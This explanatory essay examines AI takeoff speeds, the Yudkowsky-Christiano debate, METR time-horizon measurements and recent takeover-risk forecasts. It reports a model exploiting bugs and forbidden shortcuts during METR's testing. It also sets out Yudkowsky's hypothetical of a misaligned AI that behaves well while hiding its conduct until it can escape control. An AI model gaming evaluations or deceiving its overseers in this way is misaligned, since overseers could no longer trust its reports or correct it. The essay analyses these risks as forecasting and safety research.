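# How to judge AI risk scenarios when the speed of progress is uncertain

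## What counts as fast progress, a jump and a takeoff

An AI risk scenario describes a sequence of future events in which artificial intelligence contributes to serious harm. In a typical one, a company automates its own AI research, the resulting systems become too capable for the controls on them, and people lose the ability to correct what those systems do. Researchers, companies and governments use such scenarios to decide what to prepare for, and the danger in many of them depends on speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a slow transition should be reasonably safe. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, his reason was that humanity would have time to coordinate and to solve the alignment problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of "jailbreaks", prompts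 that get round a language model's safeguards. Developers now fix these after someone finds them. If capability rose fast enough, they might have to fix them all before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely before a repair was ready.

Forecasters are very unsure how fast AI will progress. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do, arrives by 2100. He then gave about a 10% chance that the last stretch of automation takes less than three months and about a 20% chance that it takes more than ten years. In the wider debate, some people expect AI capability to jump, some expect it to rise continuously but very fast, and others expect bottlenecks to keep change slow. People on all sides mean different things by "fast" and "sudden",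 so some of their disagreement is only about words.

### Rate, acceleration and jumps

Take an invented score for AI ability, with one reading a year.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, steady rate | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 |
| Rising rate | 100 | 102 | 106 | 114 | 130 |
| Jump | 100 | 102 | 104 | 144 | 146 |

A gain of 20 points every year is fast progress, and anyone could have predicted it by extending a straight line. Gains of 2, 4, 8 and 16 points start small but double each year, which is acceleration. In the bottom row, progress is 2 points a year except in year 3, when it jumps by 40. The steady row has no jump but ends at 180, higher than the row with the jump, which ends at 146.

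A jump, or discontinuity, is an advance far above what past progress on the same measure would have predicted. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, sizes it in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ previous yearly rate − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year and now stands at 800. The increase equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years it took gives a discontinuity of 95 years. By the same calculation, the jump in the table is 40 ÷ 2 − 1, or 19 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large, and it found both to be rare among past technologies. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around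 the development of AGI* puts a 2007 advance in computer chess at a little over five years.

On this definition a jump is a departure from a trend, so whether a gain counts as a jump depends on the gains before it. A gain of 20 points in a year is normal in the steady row, but after years of 2-point gains it would be a nine-year discontinuity. The result also depends on which trend the researcher fits. Someone who averages the first three years of the accelerating row gets about 4.7 points a year, so the 16 points of year 4 look like a small discontinuity of 2.4 years. Someone who noticed that the gains were doubling would find no discontinuity. AI Impacts leaves this choice to the researcher's judgement, usually between a straight line and an exponential, and calls a discontinuity "robust" only when it clearly breaks with an established trend. The choice of measure also affects the result.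 For the cotton gin, a researcher could track cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning it, or the number of gins in use, and a new machine need not change them all equally.

Many measures of AI grow exponentially, which makes the word "rate" ambiguous. A quantity that doubles every four months rises by a larger amount each time, but its growth rate is constant. Acceleration on such a measure means a shorter doubling time, while on a measure in points, like the one in the table, it means more points per year.

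Acceleration can be hard to tell from a jump while it is happening. If AI systems help build better AI systems, each step makes the next one somewhat quicker. AI Impacts points out that this feedback would not strictly be a discontinuity, since no single step is much faster than the one before, but it could look much like one from the outside. This difficulty already arises with current data. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step up at one model, Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate. He thinks the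 models Anthropic has kept internal rule out that reading, which leaves a rising rate as the explanation.

### Definitions of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Writers measure it in at least three ways.

Bostrom measured takeoff speed by the calendar time it takes to go from a machine of roughly human level to strong superintelligence, a level far above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, which collects the competing usages, records the objection that calendar time does not measure what matters for safety, which is how much alignment work people can finish in the interval.

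The result also depends on where the measurement starts. Davidson measured from when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it could do all of them, and gave about a 25% chance to a takeoff of under a year and 50% to one of under three years. When he applied the same percentages to tasks within AI research and development alone, his estimates fell to about 10% and 30%. The figures differ because he expects AI research to automate earlier than the rest of the economy, so by the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it can already do well over 20% of those in AI research, and automation there is moving quickly.

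Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. He expects a slow takeoff, because weaker versions of a powerful AI should arrive first and already have large effects. Even a slow takeoff would require growth of about 19% a year to double output in four years, several times the world economy's current rate. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the general form of the test to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. It found only two apparent cases of fast takeoff, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, in sparser records, around the beginning of agriculture. Output might also never double within a year. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* labels this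 outcome "no takeoff" and notes that it is compatible with superintelligent computers.

Other writers compare takeoff with the trend before it. They call a takeoff continuous if AI develops roughly as past trends would suggest, whether that takes two years or fifty. Again, it is hard to decide which past period to extrapolate from. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* notes that technology moved much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster in 1800 who extended the earlier trend would have missed the industrial revolution.

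Some uses of "takeoff" concern who grows rather than how fast. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff", a single AI outstrips the rest of the world's ability to control it. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed and expected growth to spread over many projects. People sometimes count him as a believer in slow takeoff for this reason, but he also argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double within months.

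The same takeoff can be fast by one definition, slow by another and continuous by a third. Suppose that people produce 100 units of output a year, that AI systems can replace them in any job, and that AI output starts at 0.0125 units and grows tenfold every year. Total output then goes from 100.0 to 100.1, 101.3, 112.5 and 225. It doubles in the final year after growing by only an eighth in all the earlier years combined, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition. Now suppose that the growth comes from running more copies of systems that stay near human level, and that strong superintelligence takes another twenty years. The same takeoff is then slow by Bostrom's definition. It is also continuous when measured by AI output, which follows one smooth curve throughout. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a future like this, in which AI advances gradually but has little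 effect on the economy until just before it dominates it.

How easily this happens depends on how fast AI output grows. One of the replies to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers the case where it triples each year. Total output then doubles within a year only once AI output has caught up with human output, when the total goes from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, the total grows from about 101 to 200, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete that doubling. The takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's test. On these simple assumptions, the boundary between slow and fast takeoff is near a tripling each year.

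The opposite combination is also possible. Useful but limited AI might double the economy in four years before one system goes from human level to superintelligence in a week. If AI systems took control before they had much effect on production, the economic test would detect nothing in time.

### Yardsticks for AI progress

World output and superintelligence don't help much in tracking AI from month to month, so forecasters use narrower measures. Most of the current argument is based on three of them.

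A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks and uses the human completion time as the measure of difficulty. An eight-hour horizon at 50% means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours, not that it could fill in for a person for a day. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling about every four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article relaying figures from The Information, reports that METR's update of 20 November 2026 puts recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one work week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

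The measure leaves out a good deal. METR explained in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that most of the tasks behind the original calculations took people eight hours or less, and that frontier models could already complete many of them, so it had to build longer ones. Scoring is also difficult. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs and used forbidden shortcuts more often than any public model METR had run on the same standard set-up, and its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those runs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

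The largest omission is work without a checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for the update and that its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that horizons on real research work are far shorter than the charts imply, and that the gap is widening. He mainly objects to treating benchmark horizons as horizons on ordinary work, and he credits METR with knowing the difference.

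The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. A combined score remains usable after models have mastered any single test, but it only reflects abilities that some benchmark covers. Points on the index also don't correspond to fixed amounts of time or money, so converting them is risky. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the rise in ECI between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so this gave Mythos Preview a horizon of 87 hours, or more than two work weeks. Months later, METR's expanded task suite gave newer models a horizon of about one work week. The suites differ, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little support for the conversion.

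Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer with four times the chips and algorithms that need a third of the computation to get the same result has twelve times the effective compute. Effective compute measures the inputs to AI, so predicting ability from it requires a separate assumption about how much ability those inputs produce. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the growth of effective compute and still disagree about whether takeoff will be fast.

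### Probability, conditions and detail

Judging a scenario means asking how probable it is and what it would require. Most published probabilities are conditional on something else happening first. Davidson's all assume AGI by 2100. A reader who gives that a 70% chance, and accepts his 25% for a takeoff of under a year, gets a 17.5% chance of both. Conditional probabilities are useful even to someone who doubts the condition, because they separate whether AGI will come from how quickly events would then move.

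Adding a requirement to a scenario cannot raise its probability, because the chance of A and B together is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI research becomes fully automated by some date. Given automation, there is a 50% chance that one company has a year's lead, and given both, a 30% chance that its government keeps the lead secret. The full story then has a probability of 6%. Most readers will still find it more believable than the claim about automation alone, because it supplies causes and a setting. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy and found it among professional forecasters as well as students.

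Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, listed the steps they thought necessary for AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, estimated the probability of each, and multiplied these to get the figure in their title. This method opens every assumption to challenge, but it can also make the forecast too low. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, and at 60% each to 0.6%, so modest pessimism about each step makes the outcome look almost impossible. Each estimate has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded, which usually makes the next step more likely. A step may also be unnecessary if there is another way to get the same result.

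*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on takeoff, sets out in ten numbered lines his argument for a fast or moderate takeoff, meaning a transition that takes minutes to years. One line is true by definition and three are conclusions. The other six are assumptions, such as that AI will not become much harder to improve as it gets smarter. If each assumption has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, all six have about a 26% chance of being true together. The probability of a fast or moderate takeoff is that 26% plus the chance that one happens even though at least one assumption is false.

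## The case that AI capability will jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the fullest case for a jump. He and Hanson debated it in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson expected AI to change the world roughly as farming and industry did, through many inventions that different people improve and build on. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from human-like to far beyond human in anywhere from a few hours to a few years. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sets out his reasons at length. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through Christiano's earlier essay arguing for gradual progress and looked for predictions on which they differed.

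Yudkowsky gives most weight to recursive self-improvement, which could be very fast without a jump in capability. His other arguments concern sudden gains in what AI can do or in what it can bring about. AI Impacts collected eleven arguments for a discontinuity, many of them close to his. It found none strong enough to raise its estimate of the chance of a discontinuity above the low base rate for technologies in general, though it calls the question open and lists what would change its view.

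### The evolution of human intelligence

Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material, and their lines separated only about seven million years ago. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains but have much the same anatomy. Yet humans have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees cannot build rockets at all. Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small change to the design of a mind can add many abilities at once. If AI works the same way, researchers could make a small change to a system of limited use and find that it can do almost everything people do.

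Yudkowsky also argues that intelligence did not get much harder to improve as evolution went on. He compares the 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus* with the 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. If each improvement had been far harder than the last, the later stretch should have been longer. Brain size also supports his argument. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. When a mutation let it do the same work with less energy, natural selection could have shrunk the brain to use less energy overall. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it took.

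This is evidence against steeply diminishing returns, which is a weaker conclusion than a jump in intelligence. Yudkowsky describes the growth of brains in the human line as steady or moderately accelerating. The jump was in the effect those brains had on the world. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) guessed that one improvement had led to another: better models of other individuals made language possible, language led to politics, and politics rewarded whoever could outwit the rest.

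Critics can also explain human success by language. People may have gone to the Moon because they can pass on knowledge and build on it over generations, in which case an AI would gain little by crossing that threshold again. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely crossed it, since AI systems could copy whole skills directly to one another. But he grants that the first ability to share knowledge might be worth more than all later improvements to it. Language models somewhat weaken his reply, because they already get much of the benefit of shared knowledge by learning from text that people have accumulated over centuries.

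Christiano's main objection is that evolution began selecting for technological ability only late. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants in its present surroundings. A chimpanzee would have gained little from being slightly better at designing tools or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities went unused for millions of years. Once human ancestors lived in a way that rewarded such abilities, selection could make those changes quickly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales shoot up when it finally hires salespeople, but only because it had neglected something obvious. AI developers look for useful abilities all the time, so they should find the easy improvements early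 rather than let them accumulate.

Yudkowsky agrees that progress will look somewhat different when people optimise for general ability on purpose, but he thinks the objection still fails to explain why so many abilities came together. Natural selection favoured people who could chip handaxes and outwit one another, and the same brains could also do nuclear physics. He takes this as proof that there are designs where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

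It does prove that such designs exist, but we can't infer from it whether developers will reach one directly or first build general systems that are not very good. AI Impacts suggests that someone who had bred animals for human-like success from the start could have produced some with chimpanzee-sized brains and somewhat worse versions of human abilities. Alexander came to think that the comparison with chimpanzees deserves little weight. That seems right, because it is a single case and selection worked very differently from the way an AI company does.

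### A missing insight

In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. If general intelligence depends on a few insights, and a system missing any one of them performs poorly, then whoever finds the last one will see a large improvement all at once, and rivals who lack it will be far behind.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which was not just a faster version of their earlier prototypes. Another is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It did far better than specialists expected, even after the first AlphaFold had surprised them. Yudkowsky grants that most of its components probably had precedents in AI research, and credits DeepMind with knowing how to combine them.

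Christiano thinks that individual projects often make such leaps but that the best system in a competitive field rarely does, because other people have already found the easy gains. He attributes the jump made by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, to a large laboratory taking up a problem in which single programmers had set the previous records. Even so, he puts the jump at a few years of progress. He expects companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time it can transform the world, so few easy gains should remain. He would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if spending rose from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

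But investors can put a lot of money into a field and still miss the part that matters. The Wright brothers spent almost nothing compared with everyone else working on transport, and Yudkowsky thinks the decisive AI project could likewise be an odd prototype at the edge of a trillion-dollar industry. The disagreement therefore depends mainly on how reliably investors recognise a promising method before it works. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Alexander.

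AI Impacts objects more generally that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused large discontinuities, so the simplicity of intelligence would not be enough to show that AI capability will jump. It would take the argument seriously if intelligence proved unusually simple even among inventions, and if simple inventions caused jumps more often than its research had found.

### A threshold of generality

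A system may also have to be good at several things before it is much use at any large task. *Hard Takeoff* (2008), another of Yudkowsky's posts from the debate, suggests that general intelligence may resemble "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". If AI systems improve steadily at planning, memory and learning from mistakes, but can't work independently until they are good at all three, then most of the benefit will come when they master the last one. Yudkowsky called the evolutionary evidence for this idea only a light suggestion.

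AI Impacts gives a more concrete example: a self-driving car can't replace a human driver until it can handle every situation on the road, including those that are hardest for computers. By then it may be far better than people at detecting cyclists, so cyclists' safety could jump when such cars become common. In the same way, the first AI that can do every part of a scientist's job may already read and calculate thousands of times faster than any scientist.

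The usual answer is that people can hand over a job one part at a time. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so automatic cars will bring no jump in navigation. AI Impacts concedes that this doesn't work for every skill, since a human driver can't make use of a computer's fast reactions. The same problem arises in research. Suppose a project takes ten days, nine for writing code and one for deciding what to try. An AI that writes the code instantly makes the project ten times faster, and further improvement in coding doesn't help. When an AI can also make the decision in a minute, the project becomes more than a thousand times faster still. Christiano expects a much less abrupt change. He thinks developers will work around people as they become the bottleneck, so that by the time people drop out of a process entirely, they will have been improving its results only a little.

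He also thinks that if general ability is so useful, it will come early, because designers would accept higher costs or slower systems to get it. The first general AI would then be weaker than a person. Yudkowsky finds this plausible but not very reassuring. Early humans could not write software, do exact arithmetic or absorb millions of books. A new general AI might start with all of those abilities, and its developer could soon run it on a hundred times as much hardware.

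### Unused hardware

That last possibility is an overhang, a stock of resources that existing methods can't use well but a new one can exploit immediately. In *Hard Takeoff* Yudkowsky argued that computers had improved much faster than the theory of how to make them think. If so, the owner of the right program could rent existing computers instead of waiting for better chips, and ability would rise as quickly as the program could spread to them.

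Yudkowsky thinks the hardware required may be modest. He points out that most people are not scientists and that scientists spend only part of their time on the hardest steps of a problem. They also repeat one another's work and explain their ideas slowly in speech. After allowing for all this, he suspects a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective computing power as humanity devotes to the problems that matter for improving AI.

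Copying the AI adds to the effect. Training an AI usually takes far more computation than running it. Suppose training a model occupies a company's chips for 100 days and takes ten million times the computation that one copy uses in a day. When training ends, the same chips can run 100,000 copies at once.

AI Impacts answers that nearly all software is cheap to copy, but it rarely causes a jump. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but those machines already have players that are almost as good. Likewise, if a new AI is only slightly better than the previous one, its copies will mostly replace copies that were almost as good. An overhang can make a jump larger, but something else has to cause it. AI Impacts also doubts that much useful hardware would be left idle, because developers would already have added more if doing so gave outsized gains.

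This objection has become stronger now that developers put large amounts of computing power into each leading model. Any remaining overhang would come from better algorithms. If a new method needed a hundredth of the computation, each existing chip could do the work of a hundred at that task, before anyone built a new factory. The hardware argument is therefore only as strong as the case that a missing insight is likely to bring such a large improvement in one step.

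### Steady improvement with sudden effects

Yudkowsky accepts that one can almost always find something that changed gradually before a sudden event, but he writes that "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways". For example, a boat that improves a little every year still reaches the next island for the first time on a particular day.

This could happen with AI on tasks that have many steps. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about one attempt in 40,000. At 99% it finishes 37% of them, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Each improvement cuts errors per step by the same factor of ten, but someone who only counted finished tasks would see the system go from almost never finishing to finishing most of the time.

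AI Impacts thinks that investment will smooth out many such thresholds. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price. Bullet speed might jump with little change in value for money. Nuclear weapons may be a real example, since their explosive power per kilogram jumped but their cost-effectiveness did not obviously jump. Christiano applies the same reasoning to AI. If some sum would buy an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier half that sum should have bought an AI that could transform the economy, and somebody would have paid for it.

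Yudkowsky thinks regulation will often prevent that earlier AI from transforming anything. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little when approval takes far longer. He expects governments to keep useful but limited systems out of many industries, and thinks only an AI strong enough to ignore governments would avoid these restrictions. Christiano doubts that every country would refuse to build more factories, robots and power lines.

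An AI's own decisions could create a threshold that investment would not remove. Yudkowsky imagines a system whose goals conflict with those of its operators. If it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, its best plan is to behave well and wait to act until it is confident that it can hide everything. A small gain in ability then completely changes its behaviour. Customers will pay for an AI that is half as good at programming, but nobody is trying to buy one that is half as good at escaping control, so there is no reason for progress at escaping control to show up gradually in the economy.

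There could still be some warning, because a weaker system might misjudge its chances and act too soon. Yudkowsky expects that operators would mistake the early signs for good behaviour, or that a competitor would carry on if they stopped. His conclusion therefore depends on claims about what AI systems will want and how companies will respond, as well as on how fast capability grows.

### What large trained models have changed

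The success of large models supports Yudkowsky's view on generality. One training method has produced systems that write code, translate and answer questions in many fields, without developers having to build each skill separately. In 2021 he cited AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and the language model GPT-3 as evidence against Hanson, who had expected AI to advance field by field. He admitted that, given what happened from 2015 to 2020, his own forecasts had been too close to Hanson's view. Christiano, however, thought that Yudkowsky's view had done badly over the same years.

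The missing-insight argument looks weaker than it did. In 2013 Yudkowsky called it "entirely pointless" to predict AI from the growth of computing power, because most progress had come from better software. Since then, developers have made great progress by training models on more data with more hardware. Christiano thought even transformers, the network design behind modern language models, were not a huge jump compared with what larger models would have achieved anyway. Yudkowsky did mention one route to a takeoff in which somebody might apply unprecedented computing power to methods that kept improving with scale. He also pointed out that many abilities seemed to arrive together between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

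Programming is the clearest test of the 2021 exchange. Christiano expected poor coding assistants followed by slightly better ones, until they greatly sped up programming. Yudkowsky said he could not claim to be very surprised by five years of stagnation or by a huge leap within two. METR's time horizons, which rely heavily on software tasks, have since doubled every few months, reaching about one work week for recent models. This is close to what Christiano described, but it is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky because he had ruled out so little.

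The best recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview. The lead reported in *Over eight months of progress in two* is a discontinuity of a little over six months by AI Impacts' formula. AI Impacts said that one substantial discontinuity in recent AI, on a measure people had already been working to improve, would make it expect more, but six months is far short of the ten years it requires to call a discontinuity substantial.

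That standard is very high for a field that moves this fast. At one doubling every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. A jump of one year's progress would multiply the time horizon by eight, from one work week to about two months. AI could therefore catch its developers unprepared with a jump far smaller than what AI Impacts calls a substantial discontinuity.

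The important threshold may also still be ahead. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he would be astonished if engineers built something like *Homo erectus* and then needed as long again to get to modern humans. If that happened, he would conclude that they had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* by a different route that didn't generalise. He later described GPT-3 similarly, as having memorised many shallow patterns. This explanation lets him accept years of useful but limited AI, but it also makes his evidence from evolution less relevant to the models that companies are building.

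### What only this view predicts

If one AI can improve itself to superintelligence in a day, Christiano thinks an AI built years earlier could have done it in a month. Yudkowsky thinks there may be no such earlier AI. He expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to appear perhaps a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it.

They also disagree about the economy. Yudkowsky expects world output to grow at about its usual rate until AI suddenly takes control. Christiano thinks output will very likely grow by 10% in some year before then, and Yudkowsky agreed that growth of that size, if AI clearly caused it, would support Christiano's view. Ordinary growth would be only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because people who expect bottlenecks to hold AI back also predict it.

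Their conversation in September 2021 ended without a bet, mostly because the events that would prove Yudkowsky right come so close to the end. They later found a narrower question, which was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky only modestly, since he had not thought it likely either.

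A test of general ability would be stronger evidence. The evaluations that METR got from AI in 2026 were useless. If the next generation of models designed better evaluations than METR's own researchers do, and improved as sharply at other work that is hard to check, a threshold of generality would look much more likely. METR would need to grade the failed designs too, because pass-or-fail scoring can make steady progress look sudden.

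## The case for progress that is continuous and very fast

Christiano thinks AI could transform the world within a few years without any jump in capability. He defends this view, usually called "slow takeoff", in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). The name is misleading because his view allows for growth far faster than the world economy has ever had.

### Worse versions come first

The argument has two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so when many people compete to build something valuable, somebody will finish a worse version first. The second is that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. AI should therefore have very large effects some time before it has its largest ones. Christiano, for example, expects AI that can make the economy grow by perhaps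 50% a year before AI that can make it grow by 100%, and he thinks the gap will probably be years rather than months or decades.

The first premise depends on competition. In a crowded field, somebody will sell a half-working machine and spend the income on improving it, whereas a lone inventor might keep working until the full one was ready. The same reasoning applies at every stage of growth. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expects an eight-year doubling of world output before a two-year doubling, and a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling.

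Christiano answers several arguments for a jump by applying the first premise again. A fully general AI might spread through the economy much faster than today's systems, but a slightly less general one would spread at some speed in between. Training a much larger model might bring a big improvement, but somebody will have trained a smaller one first. AI that is good at improving itself will follow AI that is mediocre at it. He accepts that AI which helps to build better AI will lead to runaway growth, but denies that the growth has to begin abruptly.

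### Why a "slow" takeoff changes the world sooner

Suppose two forecasters both expect superintelligence in 2040. The one who expects a jump thinks 2039 will look much like today. The one who agrees with Christiano thinks world output will double between 2034 and 2038, so she expects AI to change the world several years earlier. Someone who hears that she believes in a slow takeoff could easily think she expects the change to come later. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes the term for causing this confusion and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

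The two forecasters also expect superintelligence to arrive in different worlds. Christiano thinks that even an AI comparable to a chimpanzee would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage in the world of 2018. But he expects that by the time such an AI exists, other people will have systems that are nearly as good, so its owner won't have that advantage.

### Worse versions that are worth little

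The second premise is easier to attack. A bomb with slightly too little uranium to sustain a chain reaction produces no nuclear explosion at all, rather than a slightly weaker one. Yudkowsky thinks AI could have a similar threshold.

Christiano agrees that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception to his rule. But physicists had a specific reason to expect a threshold. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others, so the reaction either dies out or multiplies. Christiano writes that he would be "pretty persuaded" by arguments of similar strength about AI, but has not found any. Coding assistants have improved gradually since then, which gives his view some support.

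Even if useful weaker systems come first, they may not come much earlier. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* roughly compares AI research with evolution. Humans evolved from chimpanzee-like ancestors in about 7 million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same share of the history of AI research, which began in the 1950s, is about one year. If AI developed in the same proportions, a chimpanzee-level system would come only a year before a human-level one, leaving the weaker system little time to double the economy. Alexander calls the comparison very unlikely and forced, and we can't use it to predict how long the interval will be. But it does show that Christiano's argument depends on people having enough time to build, sell and adopt the weaker system before the stronger one arrives.

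Christiano has become less confident of having that time. He used to give about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff by his own economic test. In a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* that is evidently his, he raised this to 40–50%, with nearly all of that probability on cases close to the boundary between fast and slow. He also lowered his estimate for truly abrupt scenarios to under 10%.

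### A century of progress in a few years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. A country cannot quickly double its number of scientists today, because each one takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, but a company with AI that can replace human researchers can copy it as soon as it has the chips to run another. Once AI systems do most of the research, the total amount of research can grow as fast as the number and quality of those systems.

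MacAskill and Moorhouse take recent progress as a reason to expect this soon. In early 2023, the best models did little better than guessing on difficult science questions, and by March 2025 the best models outscored experts with doctorates.

Progress can become very fast without a sudden jump. Suppose technology makes one ordinary year's worth of progress in the first year, and the amount doubles each year after that. The yearly amounts are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, which add up to 127 ordinary years' worth of progress in seven years. After four years the total is only 15, and just over half of the 127 comes in the last year.

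Human institutions would not speed up as much as technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "asymmetric acceleration". In the example above, a government elected at the start of the fourth year would have to deal with 120 years' worth of new technology in one four-year term. AI could help officials draft laws and find evidence, but voters, courts and negotiators would still need time to understand what they were deciding.

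The decisions would also be hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse call these developments "grand challenges". They include new weapons of mass destruction, a seizure of power by whoever controls the strongest AI, the rights of digital minds, and the division of resources in space. Many people who expect superintelligence think it can solve the other problems itself if it has the right goals. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some challenges will arise before it exists, and that the chance to deal with others may have passed by then. For example, if a small group used an early system to take over a country, better advice from a later system might come too late for everyone else.

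The weak point in MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast is the step from more research to more technology. A hundred times as many researchers would not produce a hundred times as many drugs if each drug still needed a two-year trial. How far the forecast holds therefore depends on how much research labour limits technological progress, compared with experiments, materials and factories.

### Christiano's forecast in November 2026

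Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit arm, the OpenAI Foundation, in September 2026. According to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Christiano said fully automated AI research could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than in the nearly ten years since the transformer. That would be roughly twenty times the average pace of those years. He was very unsure when full automation would come, and Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* gives his range as several months to several years.

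Two months later he was more alarmed. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 16 November, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if developers do not slow down. He described AI that would be much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. Patel's introduction describes this as AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano used the same phrase in a passage quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), saying it was urgent to find out whether such AI was three, six or twelve months away.

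The one-in-three figure is the chance that such an AI exists, not that it takes over. Christiano put the risk of a takeover within the year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions that slow them down. In a lecture the week before, reproduced in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip". He also said that all such numbers are subjective opinions, unsupported by any quantitative model or class of past cases.

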